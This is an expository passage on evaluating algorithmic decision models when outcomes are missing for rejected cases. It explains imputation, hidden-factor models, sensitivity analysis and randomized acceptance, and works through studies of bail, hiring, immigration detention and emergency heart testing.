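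The crudest imputation gives every missing case the same outcome, as when a hospital database counts untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens propose replacing that assumption with expectation-maximization, which gives each untested patient a probability of disease, retrains the model on those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the probabilities stop changing. But repeating the steps does not in itself add information. In the earlier example of a thousand defendants with identical files, a procedure that used only the file would arrive at an estimate of 10%, the risk among released defendants, when the true risk was 25%.

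Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, show how much can depend on such an imputation. They studied 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences in which a judge either released the defendant without payment or set bail. Their rule gives points for youth and missed court dates, and releases anyone who scores below 10.5. A 20-year-old with one missed date scores 14 and must post bail, while a 35-year-old with two missed dates scores 10 and is released.

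The researchers used a regression on the recorded features to predict whether each defendant would miss court under either decision. They used the recorded outcome where the rule agreed with the judge and the prediction where it didn't. Their failure rate is slightly broader than the one used so far because it also includes people who post bail and then miss court.

By this estimate, the rule would release 84% of defendants without payment, compared with the judges' 69%, and missed court dates would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. But for at least 15% of defendants, a judge set bail and the rule would not, and their outcomes are imputed. If these defendants would miss court 10 percentage points more often than the regression predicts, the overall rate under the rule would be at least 15.1%.

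The judges had some reason to treat defendants with bail set differently. About 45% of them eventually got out, and about a fifth of those released missed court (9% of all defendants with bail set), compared with 15% of defendants released without payment. Information in the case file may explain this difference, but the regression can't show whether the judges also noticed something that wasn't in the file.

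### Inferring a hidden factor from the decision

A judge's decision is evidence about what the file leaves out. If a very lenient judge jails someone with a clean record, the judge probably saw something alarming. The same decision by a judge who jails half of all defendants is weaker evidence.

An analyst can use this evidence by modeling decisions and outcomes together. Let U be a single hidden risk factor, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Then

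P(Y = 1 | X, U) = σ(α + βX + β_U · U),

P(D = 1 | J = j, X, U) = σ(λ_j − γX − γ_U · U).

A high U makes failure more likely and release less likely. Each judge has a separate leniency λ_j, but all judges respond to X and U in the same way. The analysis has four steps:

1. Fit both equations to the records of all judges, using the outcomes of released defendants only.
2. For each jailed defendant, work out which values of U are likely. The probability of a value u is proportional to its frequency among all defendants multiplied by the chance that this judge would jail someone with that file and that u.
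3. Average the risk of failure over those values of U.
4. Use the result as the defendant's imputed risk.

In a simpler version, U is a warning sign that a defendant either shows or doesn't. Suppose all defendants have the same file and 20% show the sign. Those with the sign have a 50% risk and the others 10%. A lenient judge jails 40% of defendants with the sign and 10% of the others, so half of those jailed have the sign and their average risk is 30%. A strict judge jails 80% of defendants with the sign and 40% of the others, so a third of those jailed have the sign and their average risk is 23%. Imputation from the file would assign both jailed groups the same risk.

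Contraction estimates the failure rate from the most lenient judge's cases alone. The joint model uses all the judges' cases, so chance affects it less, and it can estimate the failure rate of a model that would accept more people than any judge did. Simulated courts show both advantages, although the estimates become less accurate beyond the highest acceptance rate in the data. Unlike contraction, the joint model needs assumptions about how the hidden factor works.

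The next table shows what can happen if those assumptions are wrong. The first court is the one just described. The second has different defendants and judges, but in both courts the sign multiplies the odds of jail by the same factor for both judges.

| | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with the sign | 20% | 11.9% |
| Risk with the sign | 50% | 100% |
| Risk without the sign | 10% | 12% |
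| Factor by which the sign multiplies the odds of jail | 6 | about 25 |
| Lenient judge: released, failure rate | 84%, 13.2% | 84%, 13.2% |
| Strict judge: released, failure rate | 52%, 6.8% | 52%, 6.8% |
| Share of all defendants who would fail if released | 18% | 22.5% |
| Risk of people the lenient judge jails | 30% | 58% |

Both courts produce the same records, but the people whom the lenient judge jails are nearly twice as risky in the second court. With two judges, the analyst has four numbers and six unknowns. Each additional judge adds two numbers and one unknown, so four judges with different leniency are usually enough to distinguish courts like these. Even then, the answer is right only if there is a single sign with two levels and every judge responds to it equally strongly. Assuming a normally distributed U instead can give a different answer.

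The estimate is least reliable for people whom nearly every judge jails, because their risk depends on extreme values of U, for which the records contain few outcomes. Differences in skill between judges also violate the model, because a skilled judge responds more strongly to the hidden factor than one who overlooks it.

### Using a known total

The two courts in the table differ in how many of all their defendants would fail, so anyone who knew that number could tell them apart. Courts don't know it, but health services sometimes know how common a disease is from surveys that test people regardless of symptoms. The average risk of the rejected cases is then

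[P(Y = 1) − failure rate] / (1 − acceptance rate).

In medicine, "accepting" a case means testing the patient, and Y = 1 means that the patient has the disease. Suppose 3% of a population has a disease. Doctors test 40% of people and find the disease in 2% of the whole population. The remaining 1% must be among the untested 60%, whose average risk is therefore about 1.7%. Assuming that untested people have the same rate as tested people would have given 5%, about three times the actual rate.

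The method needs an accurate total for the right population. If the true prevalence is 3.6% instead of 3%, the average risk of the untested patients rises from 1.7% to 2.7%. An analyst who used 3% would underestimate the prevalence by one sixth but the risk of the untested by more than a third, because the tested patients account for most of the cases.

A known total also gives only an average risk. The missing cases could be spread evenly among untested people or concentrated in a group that doctors tend to overlook. A model that recommends tests for that group would look very different in the two situations. To estimate risks for separate groups, the analyst can combine the total with the equations for the hidden factor and discard any version of those equations whose average risk doesn't match the total.

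### Assuming a hidden factor of a given strength

A sensitivity analysis assumes a strength for a hidden factor and calculates how far that factor could change the results. Jung and colleagues use a method that Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983. They assume a hidden factor that multiplies both the odds that a judge sets bail and the odds that the defendant misses court.

Suppose judges release 69% of defendants with a particular file, and 15% of those released fail. If half of all defendants with that file show the sign, the jailed defendants have the following risk.

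| Factor by which the sign multiplies both odds | Risk of the jailed defendants |
|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 15.0% |
| 2 | 16.5% |
| 3 | 18.7% |
| 6 | 24.3% |
| 10 | 29.4% |

A sign that doubles both odds adds only 1.5 percentage points to the risk of the jailed group, because many people with the sign go free and many without it go to jail. A conclusion can therefore hold when the odds are doubled or tripled and still be wrong in a court where judges see much more than the file contains.

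*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* also checks the imputation by repeating it separately for each judge. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%, so the share of cases needing an imputed outcome varies greatly. If hidden factors mattered a lot, the estimated results of a rule should change systematically with that share. Jung and colleagues concluded that their findings were robust to hidden differences between defendants.

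In *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, three of the same researchers and a new co-author (Jung, Shroff and colleagues, 2020) put the doubling and tripling of odds to a harder test. They built an artificial version of the same court data in which they knew what each defendant would do under either decision, then hid most of the recorded features. One version kept only age, another kept age and gender, and a third also kept the number of previous missed court dates. The ranges from doubling or tripling the odds often missed the true result, and they were about equally wide in all three versions, although the first hid much more than the third.

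The 2020 paper proposes to let the data influence the strength of the hidden factor. Its equations are much like those for the joint model, with a normally distributed U, but they don't use the judge's identity. Instead, the method divides defendants into groups by predicted risk and gives each group its own coefficients, including those for U. Neighbouring groups must have similar coefficients. The number of groups controls how much hidden selection the analysis allows, because smaller groups give wider ranges.

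The researchers used the artificial data to choose the group size. With 1,000 cases per group, the ranges contained the true results in all three versions and were wider when more features were hidden. They then applied this group size to 10,000 real cases they had set aside.

Imputation from the file gave failure rates below the new ranges for rules that release almost everyone, so it was too optimistic about those rules. It was too pessimistic about rules that require bail from almost everyone. This pattern would arise if judges release people who are safer than their files suggest. The ranges also widened as the rules moved further from what the judges had done. Some rules still appeared to release more people than the judges did and produce fewer missed court dates.

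That result is stronger evidence than the original imputation, but it depends on how closely the artificial data resembled the real court. The researchers hid features that a clerk had recorded, and they generated the artificial outcomes with logistic regressions, which their method also uses. What a judge notices in person may matter more than a missing gender or criminal history, or may matter only for a few unusual defendants. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can infer the amount of hidden selection from the observed data alone, and that an unreasonable model of it would produce poor ranges.

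### Treating consistent rejections as failures

If every judge jails a certain type of defendant, the records contain no outcomes for that type. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested in 2018 that such agreement among experts could be used to fill in the missing outcomes. Their method assumes that experts are right about any type of case they almost always reject.

The analyst first trains a model to predict the human decision, which is recorded for every case. If a case's predicted chance of acceptance is below 5%, the analyst assigns it the outcome the experts evidently expected. In a bail court, the analyst labels the jailed defendants in that group as failures. The analyst then trains the final model on these labels and the recorded outcomes, and can reweight the remaining cases in the usual way.

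De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on calls to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the outcome is whether the authorities remove the child from home within two years. The unlabelled cases are the ones workers consider safe, so the method labels consistently dismissed calls as "no removal" rather than as failures. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables per report.

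On the real records, the additional labels made no difference to overall accuracy. Workers rarely dismissed a type of call consistently enough to qualify, so the method changed few labels. The researchers then altered the data, counting a call as dismissed and the child as safe unless the predicted chance of an investigation was above 90%. A model trained only on investigated calls performed poorly on calls workers confidently dismissed, and the additional labels corrected this. Evaluating the model on investigated calls alone did not reveal the problem.

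This experiment shows how badly a model can generalize to cases that experts never pass on. It can't show whether real experts are as reliable as the method requires, because the researchers made the artificial workers right about every call they dismissed.

#### Agreement among many experts

A 5% chance of acceptance may also reflect the habits of one person. If a single call worker handles nearly all calls on weekend nights and dismisses one type of report, a model will assign a high probability to dismissal in those cases, even though no colleague agrees. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to detect this when only one expert decides each case.

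They calculate how a prediction would change if one expert's past cases counted slightly more in training. For expert h, with n_h past cases, let each of those cases have the weight 1 + ε. The expert's influence on the prediction for a file x is

influence = (1 / n_h) × rate of change of the predicted P(D = 1 | x) as ε increases from zero.

A formula gives this rate without retraining the model for every expert. Experts count as agreeing on a prediction if many of them influence it and push it mostly in the same direction, or if none has a noticeable influence. Suppose three experts have influences of 8, 1 and 1 on a prediction. The first accounts for 80% of the total, so the apparent agreement may be one person's opinion. Influences of 3, 3 and 4 in the same direction would be better evidence of a shared view.

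Where experts agree, the method uses their decision as the label, and elsewhere it keeps the recorded outcome. The 2021 paper applies this to cases with recorded outcomes as well as those with missing ones. A family may need help even if nobody removes the child, so removal is an incomplete measure of risk. If workers consistently investigate a type of report, the method can label those cases as high-risk even when no removal follows. In the hotline data, this improved the model's precision for high-risk cases that the removal records did not capture. An analyst who wants only to predict removals would have to leave the recorded outcomes unchanged.

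#### When experts share a bias

The method works only if the experts are right when they agree. Suppose all judges in a court jail people without a fixed address. These people make up 50 of 1,000 defendants, and 5 of them would fail if released. The method labels all 50 as failures. If a new model would release them, the method counts 50 failures against it instead of 5, which raises its estimated failure rate by 4.5 percentage points. A model that copies the judges avoids this penalty. The labels also affect training, since a model trained on them learns to predict that people without a fixed address will fail.

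Counting these people as failures is the worst case in the bounds from the previous sections, so the labels can't make a model's failure rate look too low. But they can hide an improvement in the cases where the judges are all wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that past decisions alone are not enough to tell whether a shared belief is correct or mistaken.

A shared bias has this effect only if it is nearly absolute. If judges jail 80% of people without a fixed address and 50% of everyone else, the first group still has a 20% chance of release, so the method doesn't change that group's outcomes. The influence calculation also excludes most biases held by only one or two experts. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions across demographic groups as a further check, though a gap between groups doesn't prove that the experts are biased.

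When judges detain most defendants of one type, the few they release can also help show whether imputed labels are plausible. Suppose judges release 300 of 10,000 such defendants, and 30 of the 300 fail. Labelling the other 9,700 as failures assumes that they would all have failed, which is ten times the rate among those released. Judges might be that good at choosing whom to release, but an analyst should have a reason to believe it before using the labels.

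### Asking experts about each case

Experts can also judge individual cases after the fact. This is most useful when the decision itself causes an outcome that could be mistaken for the missing one. For example, doctors predict whether a comatose patient will recover when deciding whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it and the patient dies, the death doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered with longer treatment.

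Suppose doctors continue treatment for 40 of 100 patients, and 16 of the 40 recover. If we take every death after withdrawal as proof that the patient could not have recovered, the estimated recovery rate for all 100 is 16%. If we apply the rate among the treated to everyone, it is 40%. A panel of specialists might instead read the other 60 files and estimate that those patients had an average 10% chance of recovering with continued treatment. This would add 6 recoveries, for an estimate of 22%.

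The panel's answers can be wrong in the same way as the original decisions. If doctors always withdraw treatment after a certain test result, the specialists on the panel have never seen such a patient recover, even if recovery is possible. A model trained on their answers would recommend withdrawal and appear to be right each time a doctor followed its advice.

An analyst can test the panel by mixing in files of patients whose treatment continued, without telling the specialists what happened. If the specialists give 50 such patients an average 20% chance of recovery and 20 of them recover, the panel is too pessimistic. Accurate estimates for these patients are reassuring, but the panel could still be wrong about the patients whose treatment ended, who were probably more seriously ill. Specialists should see only the information available at the time of the decision, since later notes could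 reveal what the doctors did.

Such panels are costly. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that qualified reviewers are scarce and the data are often confidential, so they tried to infer agreement from existing decisions instead.

### Accepting doubtful cases to learn their outcomes

A decision-maker can replace imputed outcomes with real ones by accepting some of the cases it would normally reject. If it chooses these cases at random, they are comparable to the cases it still rejects in both recorded and unrecorded respects. Random selection also gives every eligible case a known chance of acceptance, so reweighting works again.

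In the running example, a court that handles 10,000 cases would have about 300 ambiguous defendants. Suppose it releases 100 of them by lottery and 20 fail. The estimated risk of the ambiguous group is 20%, with a 95% margin of about 8 percentage points. Since the group makes up only 3% of the caseload, that margin adds about a quarter of a percentage point of uncertainty to the model's failure rate. Without the lottery, the missing outcomes left a 3-point range for that rate. The lottery leads to 20 additional failures, but 80 people also avoid needless detention.

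The lottery needs to cover only cases where the model and the human disagree, so it can be small. Releasing people whom both would jail causes failures without helping to estimate the model's failure rate.

Lenders can weigh this cost against future profit. Suppose a default costs 1 and a repaid loan earns 0.2. A lender has never accepted a certain type of applicant, whose risk of default is either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. At 10%, each loan earns 0.08 on average, and at 30% it loses 0.16. The expected result is a loss of 0.04, so a lender who considers only the next loan will refuse it. The same reasoning applies to every later applicant of this type, so the lender never learns which risk is correct.

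A trial of 50 loans would cost 2 on average. If the lender then accepts future applicants of this type only when 9 or fewer of the 50 default, it will make the right choice about 97% of the time. With 1,000 future applicants, the trial raises expected profit by about 34 after subtracting its cost. With only 20, even perfect knowledge would be worth just 0.8, which is less than the trial would cost.

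Random acceptances could also break the loop in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, where a lender accepts only one type of applicant and keeps retraining its model on that type. Accepting a few applicants of the other type at random would supply the missing outcomes. The lender could accept fewer of them as its estimates become more precise, but would need to accept more again if the economy or the applicants changed.

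In a bail court, such an experiment may lead to crimes against people who never agreed to it. A court could randomize only defendants with a low predicted risk and less serious charges, but it would then learn nothing about the other defendants.

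## Results in hiring, immigration detention and medicine

Bail courts suit these methods unusually well because even the strictest group of New York judges released 60.6% of defendants. Recruiters, immigration officers and emergency doctors accept a far smaller share of their cases. A large company may interview 5% of applicants, and a hospital may test 3% of emergency patients for a heart attack. Their records contain outcomes for only a small share of the people a new model might select, so the evaluation depends more on assumptions or on outcomes from another source.

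### Recruiters who decide whom to interview

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. A recruiter reads each application and decides whether to grant a first interview, which counts as acceptance here. A failure (Y = 1) is an interview that doesn't lead to a hire. Recruiters turn down about 95% of applicants, and 90% of interviews end in failure.

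The researchers trained two models on applications from before 2018 and tested them on 39,947 later ones. One, a conventional supervised model, picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of getting hired. The other, an upper confidence bound model, adds a bonus for applicants who differ from those in its training data, because interviewing them would teach the company more. Each model selects as many people as the recruiters did.

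The simplest comparison uses only applicants whom recruiters interviewed. Li and colleagues trained another model to imitate the recruiters' choices, then looked at interviewees whom this imitation model and the supervised model ranked differently. The company hired 17% to 20% of those the supervised model ranked higher and 5% to 8% of those the imitation model ranked higher. The outcome is known for every applicant in this comparison, but it leaves out recruiters' success in screening out hopeless applicants.

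To cover the whole applicant pool, the researchers reweighted the interviewees by their estimated chance of an interview.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Upper confidence bound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that lead to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Failure rate, as a share of all applicants | 5.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |

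The failure rates follow from the first row, because recruiters interviewed 5.7% of the later applicants. Both models would find far more people the company wants to hire, but the supervised model would cut the Black and Hispanic share of those selected by more than half, while the other would more than double it.

The models' estimated hiring rates depend on the assumption that applicants with the same recorded features are equally promising whether or not a recruiter interviewed them. This assumption is more plausible here than in a courtroom. These recruiters never meet applicants, and they generally see no cover letters because the company's software turns each application into a standard set of fields. They still see some details that the models lack, such as the name of a university rather than just its rank. Because so few applicants are interviewed, the weights are also large, so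 a few surprising hires can move the estimate.

### What lenient recruiters add

The company assigns applicants to recruiters at random, and Li and colleagues compare recruiters after adjusting for job type, level and location. A recruiter's leniency predicted whether an applicant got an interview but did not predict the applicant's recorded characteristics, as expected with random assignment.

Among recruiters who reviewed more than 50 applications, the one at the 75th percentile had a pass rate 50% higher than the one at the 25th. Chance could produce much of that gap, since it would be about as large if every recruiter had a long-run pass rate of 5% and reviewed 156 applications (the average in the data). But some of the difference must be real, because a recruiter's pass rate for other applicants helped predict each decision.

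Li and colleagues use the variation in recruiters' strictness to check whether recruiters notice something valuable that the data omit. If recruiters do notice it, the applicants strict recruiters choose to interview should be stronger, because they had to meet a higher standard. But the company hired about the same share of interviewees from strict and lenient recruiters, or a slightly larger share from lenient ones, and the result was similar after adjusting for applicants' recorded features. A prediction learned from lenient recruiters' interviewees should therefore be about right, on average, for strict recruiters' interviewees, though it could be wrong for particular kinds of applicant.

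Noise weakens this check, because randomly misclassifying recruiters as strict or lenient would make any true relationship look smaller. As in the bail study, the check also leaves out people whom even lenient decision-makers reject, and in hiring they are the great majority of applicants.

Researchers can also use this variation in recruiters' leniency to evaluate the models without assuming that interviewed and rejected applicants are alike. For example, out of 1,000 applicants with high model scores, strict recruiters would interview 60, leading to 9 hires, while lenient recruiters would interview 90, leading to 15. The 30 additional interviews lead to 6 more hires, a rate of 20%. If 30 additional interviews among low-scoring applicants lead to only 1 more hire, the company would do better to be lenient with high scorers and strict with low scorers.

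Li and colleagues found for both models that, among applicants whose interview depended on the recruiter, high scorers were more likely to get the job. In this group, high scorers were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic under the upper confidence bound model, but less likely under the supervised model. The comparison requires recruiters to rank applicants in roughly the same way, and Li and colleagues report that strict and lenient recruiters appear to do so. The results support following the models in borderline cases, a much smaller change than letting them choose every interviewee.

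Missing outcomes also limit what the upper confidence bound model can learn from old records. If it selects 50 theater majors and recruiters interviewed only 5 of them, it can learn only from those 5. If recruiters had picked the best 5, the model would overestimate theater majors and select even more of them.

The company itself decides whom to hire, so a model that predicts hiring may learn the interviewers' prejudices along with their good judgment. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data have performance ratings. Among them, those with higher model scores tended to have better ratings, while those the recruiters preferred tended to have worse ones. But the group is too small and too heavily selected to show whether the models find better employees.

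### Prisons with different release rates

In immigration detention, researchers can compare institutions instead of individuals. Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi (2022) used machine learning to support decisions about whom to detain. Chen and colleagues describe the study as extending contraction by using the nearly random assignment of people to prisons with different release rates. Records from lenient prisons then help to show what would happen if strict ones released more people. MIT Sloan (2022) lists the paper as *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Public Policy*, then in a second round of review at *Operations Research*.

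Using prisons as the decision-makers makes it harder to argue that outcomes depend only on the release decision. Suppose a lenient prison also gave detainees better access to lawyers, who reminded them of their hearings. The resulting drop in missed hearings would be wrongly attributed to the model, as in the example of the court that telephones defendants.

The number of releases is a more basic constraint. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* examines how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement altered its risk-scoring tool in 2017. The earlier version had three possible outputs: detain the person, release them, or pass the case to a supervisor. The altered version never recommended release, and officers' releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. According to The Intercept (2020), records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union show that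 the agency had already removed the tool's bond recommendation in 2015.

An analyst could treat the period before the 2017 change as a lenient decision-maker and the period after it as a strict one. If failures fell from 1 to 0.4 per 100 decisions, the 5 people per 100 whom officers released only under the old tool would have a 12% risk. This calculation assumes that officers saw similar people in both periods, and it doesn't estimate the risk for the 90% whom officers detained even under the old tool. A single lenient office or prison might provide more outcomes than the national average suggests. But a policy change can remove much of that leniency, along with the data needed to evaluate a model that would release more people.

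### Emergency doctors who decide whom to test

In medicine, accepting a case means testing the patient, so a useful model accepts the riskiest patients rather than the safest. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits at a large hospital from 2010 to 2015. Doctors tested patients for a blocked heart artery in 2.9% of visits, using either a stress test or catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries to look for a blockage. A test counted as positive if the patient then received a stent or bypass surgery, which happened after 14.6% of tests.

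To find unnecessary tests, the researchers needed outcomes only for patients whom doctors had tested. Among the tenth of these patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% tested positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The researchers calculated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life gained.

Finding patients whom doctors should have tested is harder, because those patients have no test result. The model predicted that testing the high-risk untested patients would produce 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible. Doctors could use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, but the main model did not include them. When the researchers added ECGs for patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and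 for all of the highest-risk untested ones. Unlike the recruiters, these doctors clearly used useful information that the model lacked.

The researchers therefore looked for harm that shows up without a test, such as death, a dangerous heart rhythm or a later diagnosis of heart damage. Within 30 days, 15.6% of untested patients in the highest-risk group had such an event, far above the 2% at which guidelines call for considering a test. Doctors may have recognized the danger but left some patients untested because they thought them too frail for treatment, but they would normally still have ordered an ECG for anyone they suspected of having a blockage. Among high-risk patients who received neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had an event.

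#### Differences between shifts

A patient's arrival time determines which triage team is on duty, and teams differ in how often their patients are later tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts after adjusting for the year, week, day and hour. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease, and their predicted risk differed only very slightly.

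| Patients | Tested on lowest-testing quarter of shifts | Tested on highest-testing quarter of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted risk | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Highest predicted risk | 5.8% | 32.3% |

Low-testing shifts cut tests by more than 80% in both groups, instead of mainly dropping the least useful ones. Stricter bail judges were similarly unselective about whom else they detained. But the gaps between shifts are probably exaggerated, because each patient's own test helped determine which quarter the shift fell in. When the researchers left out the patient's own case, the testing rate for the highest-risk patients on a Monday evening ranged only from 16.8% on the lowest-testing tenth of shifts to 19.9% on the highest.

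More testing had no detectable effect on the health of patients as a whole. Among those at highest risk, one-year mortality was 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of about a third. This supports the claim that doctors overlook patients who need a test, but an effect this large is hard to believe. Even if testing rose by the full 26.5 points in the table, it would have to prevent about one death for every ten additional patients tested, which is more than the whole group's mortality rate of about 7.6%. With the narrower range of testing rates, each test would have to prevent several times as many deaths. Patients who are tested only on high-testing shifts may be unusually ill, but chance or other differences between shifts may also have enlarged the estimate.

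Mullainathan and Obermeyer's most cautious proposal is that every shift test patients in the highest-risk fifth as often as the quarter of shifts that test the most already do. This would increase the total number of tests by 15.6%. They do not propose testing everyone in that group, because their comparison contains no information about patients whom no shift would test.

### When the missing information reverses the ranking

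Missing information can lead a model to rank low-risk patients above high-risk ones, which is worse than making its predictions too high or too low. Schubert and colleagues show how this happens when a model predicts acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, from an ECG alone. Some forms of the illness show clearly on an ECG, but others may not show at all.

In the following invented example, doctors test most patients with an abnormal ECG, but they test patients with a normal ECG only when symptoms or blood results worry them.

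| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the disease | 50 (5%) | 250 (25%) |
| Tested | 60 | 800 |
| Have the disease, among tested | 40 (67%) | 200 (25%) |
| Have the disease, among untested | 10 of 940 (1%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

A model trained on the tested patients predicts a higher risk for those with a normal ECG. This is correct for tested patients, but a normal ECG means a lower risk among untested patients and among all patients together. Reweighting on the ECG does not help, just as reweighting did not help with the defendants with identical files.

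A team that tests more people would reveal the problem. Suppose it tests 260 patients with normal ECGs instead of 60 and finds 45 cases instead of 40. The 200 additional tests find only 5 cases, or 2.5%, so the high rate among the original 60 came from the way doctors chose them.

Schubert and colleagues tested several corrections in a simulation where 70% of cases were invisible on the ECG. They used the same measure of ranking as the bail study, on which 0.5 is no better than chance. Among untested patients, the ordinary model scored 0.378, and weights based on the model's input did not change the score. Weights based on everything that influenced testing raised it to 0.638, but an analyst with real records would not have all that information. Training the model to predict only the visible form of the disease ranked patients as well as those weights did.

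In real emergency data, Schubert and colleagues compared 2,437 visits that led to catheterization with 65,854 that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. They trained three ECG models on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass, and the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among those patients. Among untested patients, the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting death or another major heart problem within 30 days, which means they tended to rank patients who had these outcomes as lower risk than patients who did not.

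The researchers also trained models on patients in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone catheterization, and applied them to the untested emergency patients. Models that predicted types of heart attack with clearer ECG signs scored 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. The rate of serious events fell from 34.3% among patients in the lowest tenth of that model's risk scores to 5.7% among those in the highest tenth.

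This is strong evidence that a model can do well among tested patients and still make dangerous errors among the rest, but weaker evidence that selective testing caused the whole reversal. Serious events followed 12.7% of the untested visits, and some had causes other than a missed blockage. Doctors may also have avoided catheterizing very frail patients, who were likely to die soon but unlikely to receive a stent. A model trained on stents could give such patients low scores even if doctors' private information about blockages played no part.

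### How much of the model's use the records cover

The table compares how many of a model's choices could lack outcomes in the four settings. The bail figures come from the New York study, and the immigration model is hypothetical.

| Setting | Human acceptance rate | Model's intended use | Model's choices without an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 82.9%, most lenient fifth of judges | Release 73.6% | At most 23% |
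| Hiring | 5.7%, average recruiter | Interview 5.7% | Anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| Immigration detention | About 10%, officers before the 2017 change | Release 30% | At least 67% |
| Heart attack, highest-risk patients | 32.3%, highest-testing quarter of shifts | Test everyone | 68% |

Only the most lenient judges accept enough people to guarantee that outcomes are observed for most of the model's choices. In hiring, a lenient recruiter and the model can choose almost entirely different people to interview because both select so few. This can happen even though the recruiter interviews more people than the model would, which appears to meet contraction's requirement.

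Suppose a lenient recruiter interviews 80 of 1,000 applicants. The model would interview 57, but the recruiter interviewed only 20 of them. If 15 of those 20 interviews led to no hire, the model's failure rate is between 1.5% and 5.2% of all applicants, depending on how many of the other 37 would also not have been hired. The recruiters' average of 5.1% lies inside that range, so one could not conclude from these records that the model is better.

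In medicine, deaths and later heart attacks can reveal some of the illness that doctors did not test for. A company's files contain no comparable evidence about rejected job applicants, but the company can gather it cheaply by interviewing some of the applicants whom the model chose and recruiters rejected. If the true hiring rate for this group were 30%, interviewing a random 100 of them would estimate it to within about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the recruiters' 10%. A wasted interview also does far less harm than a mistaken release from detention.
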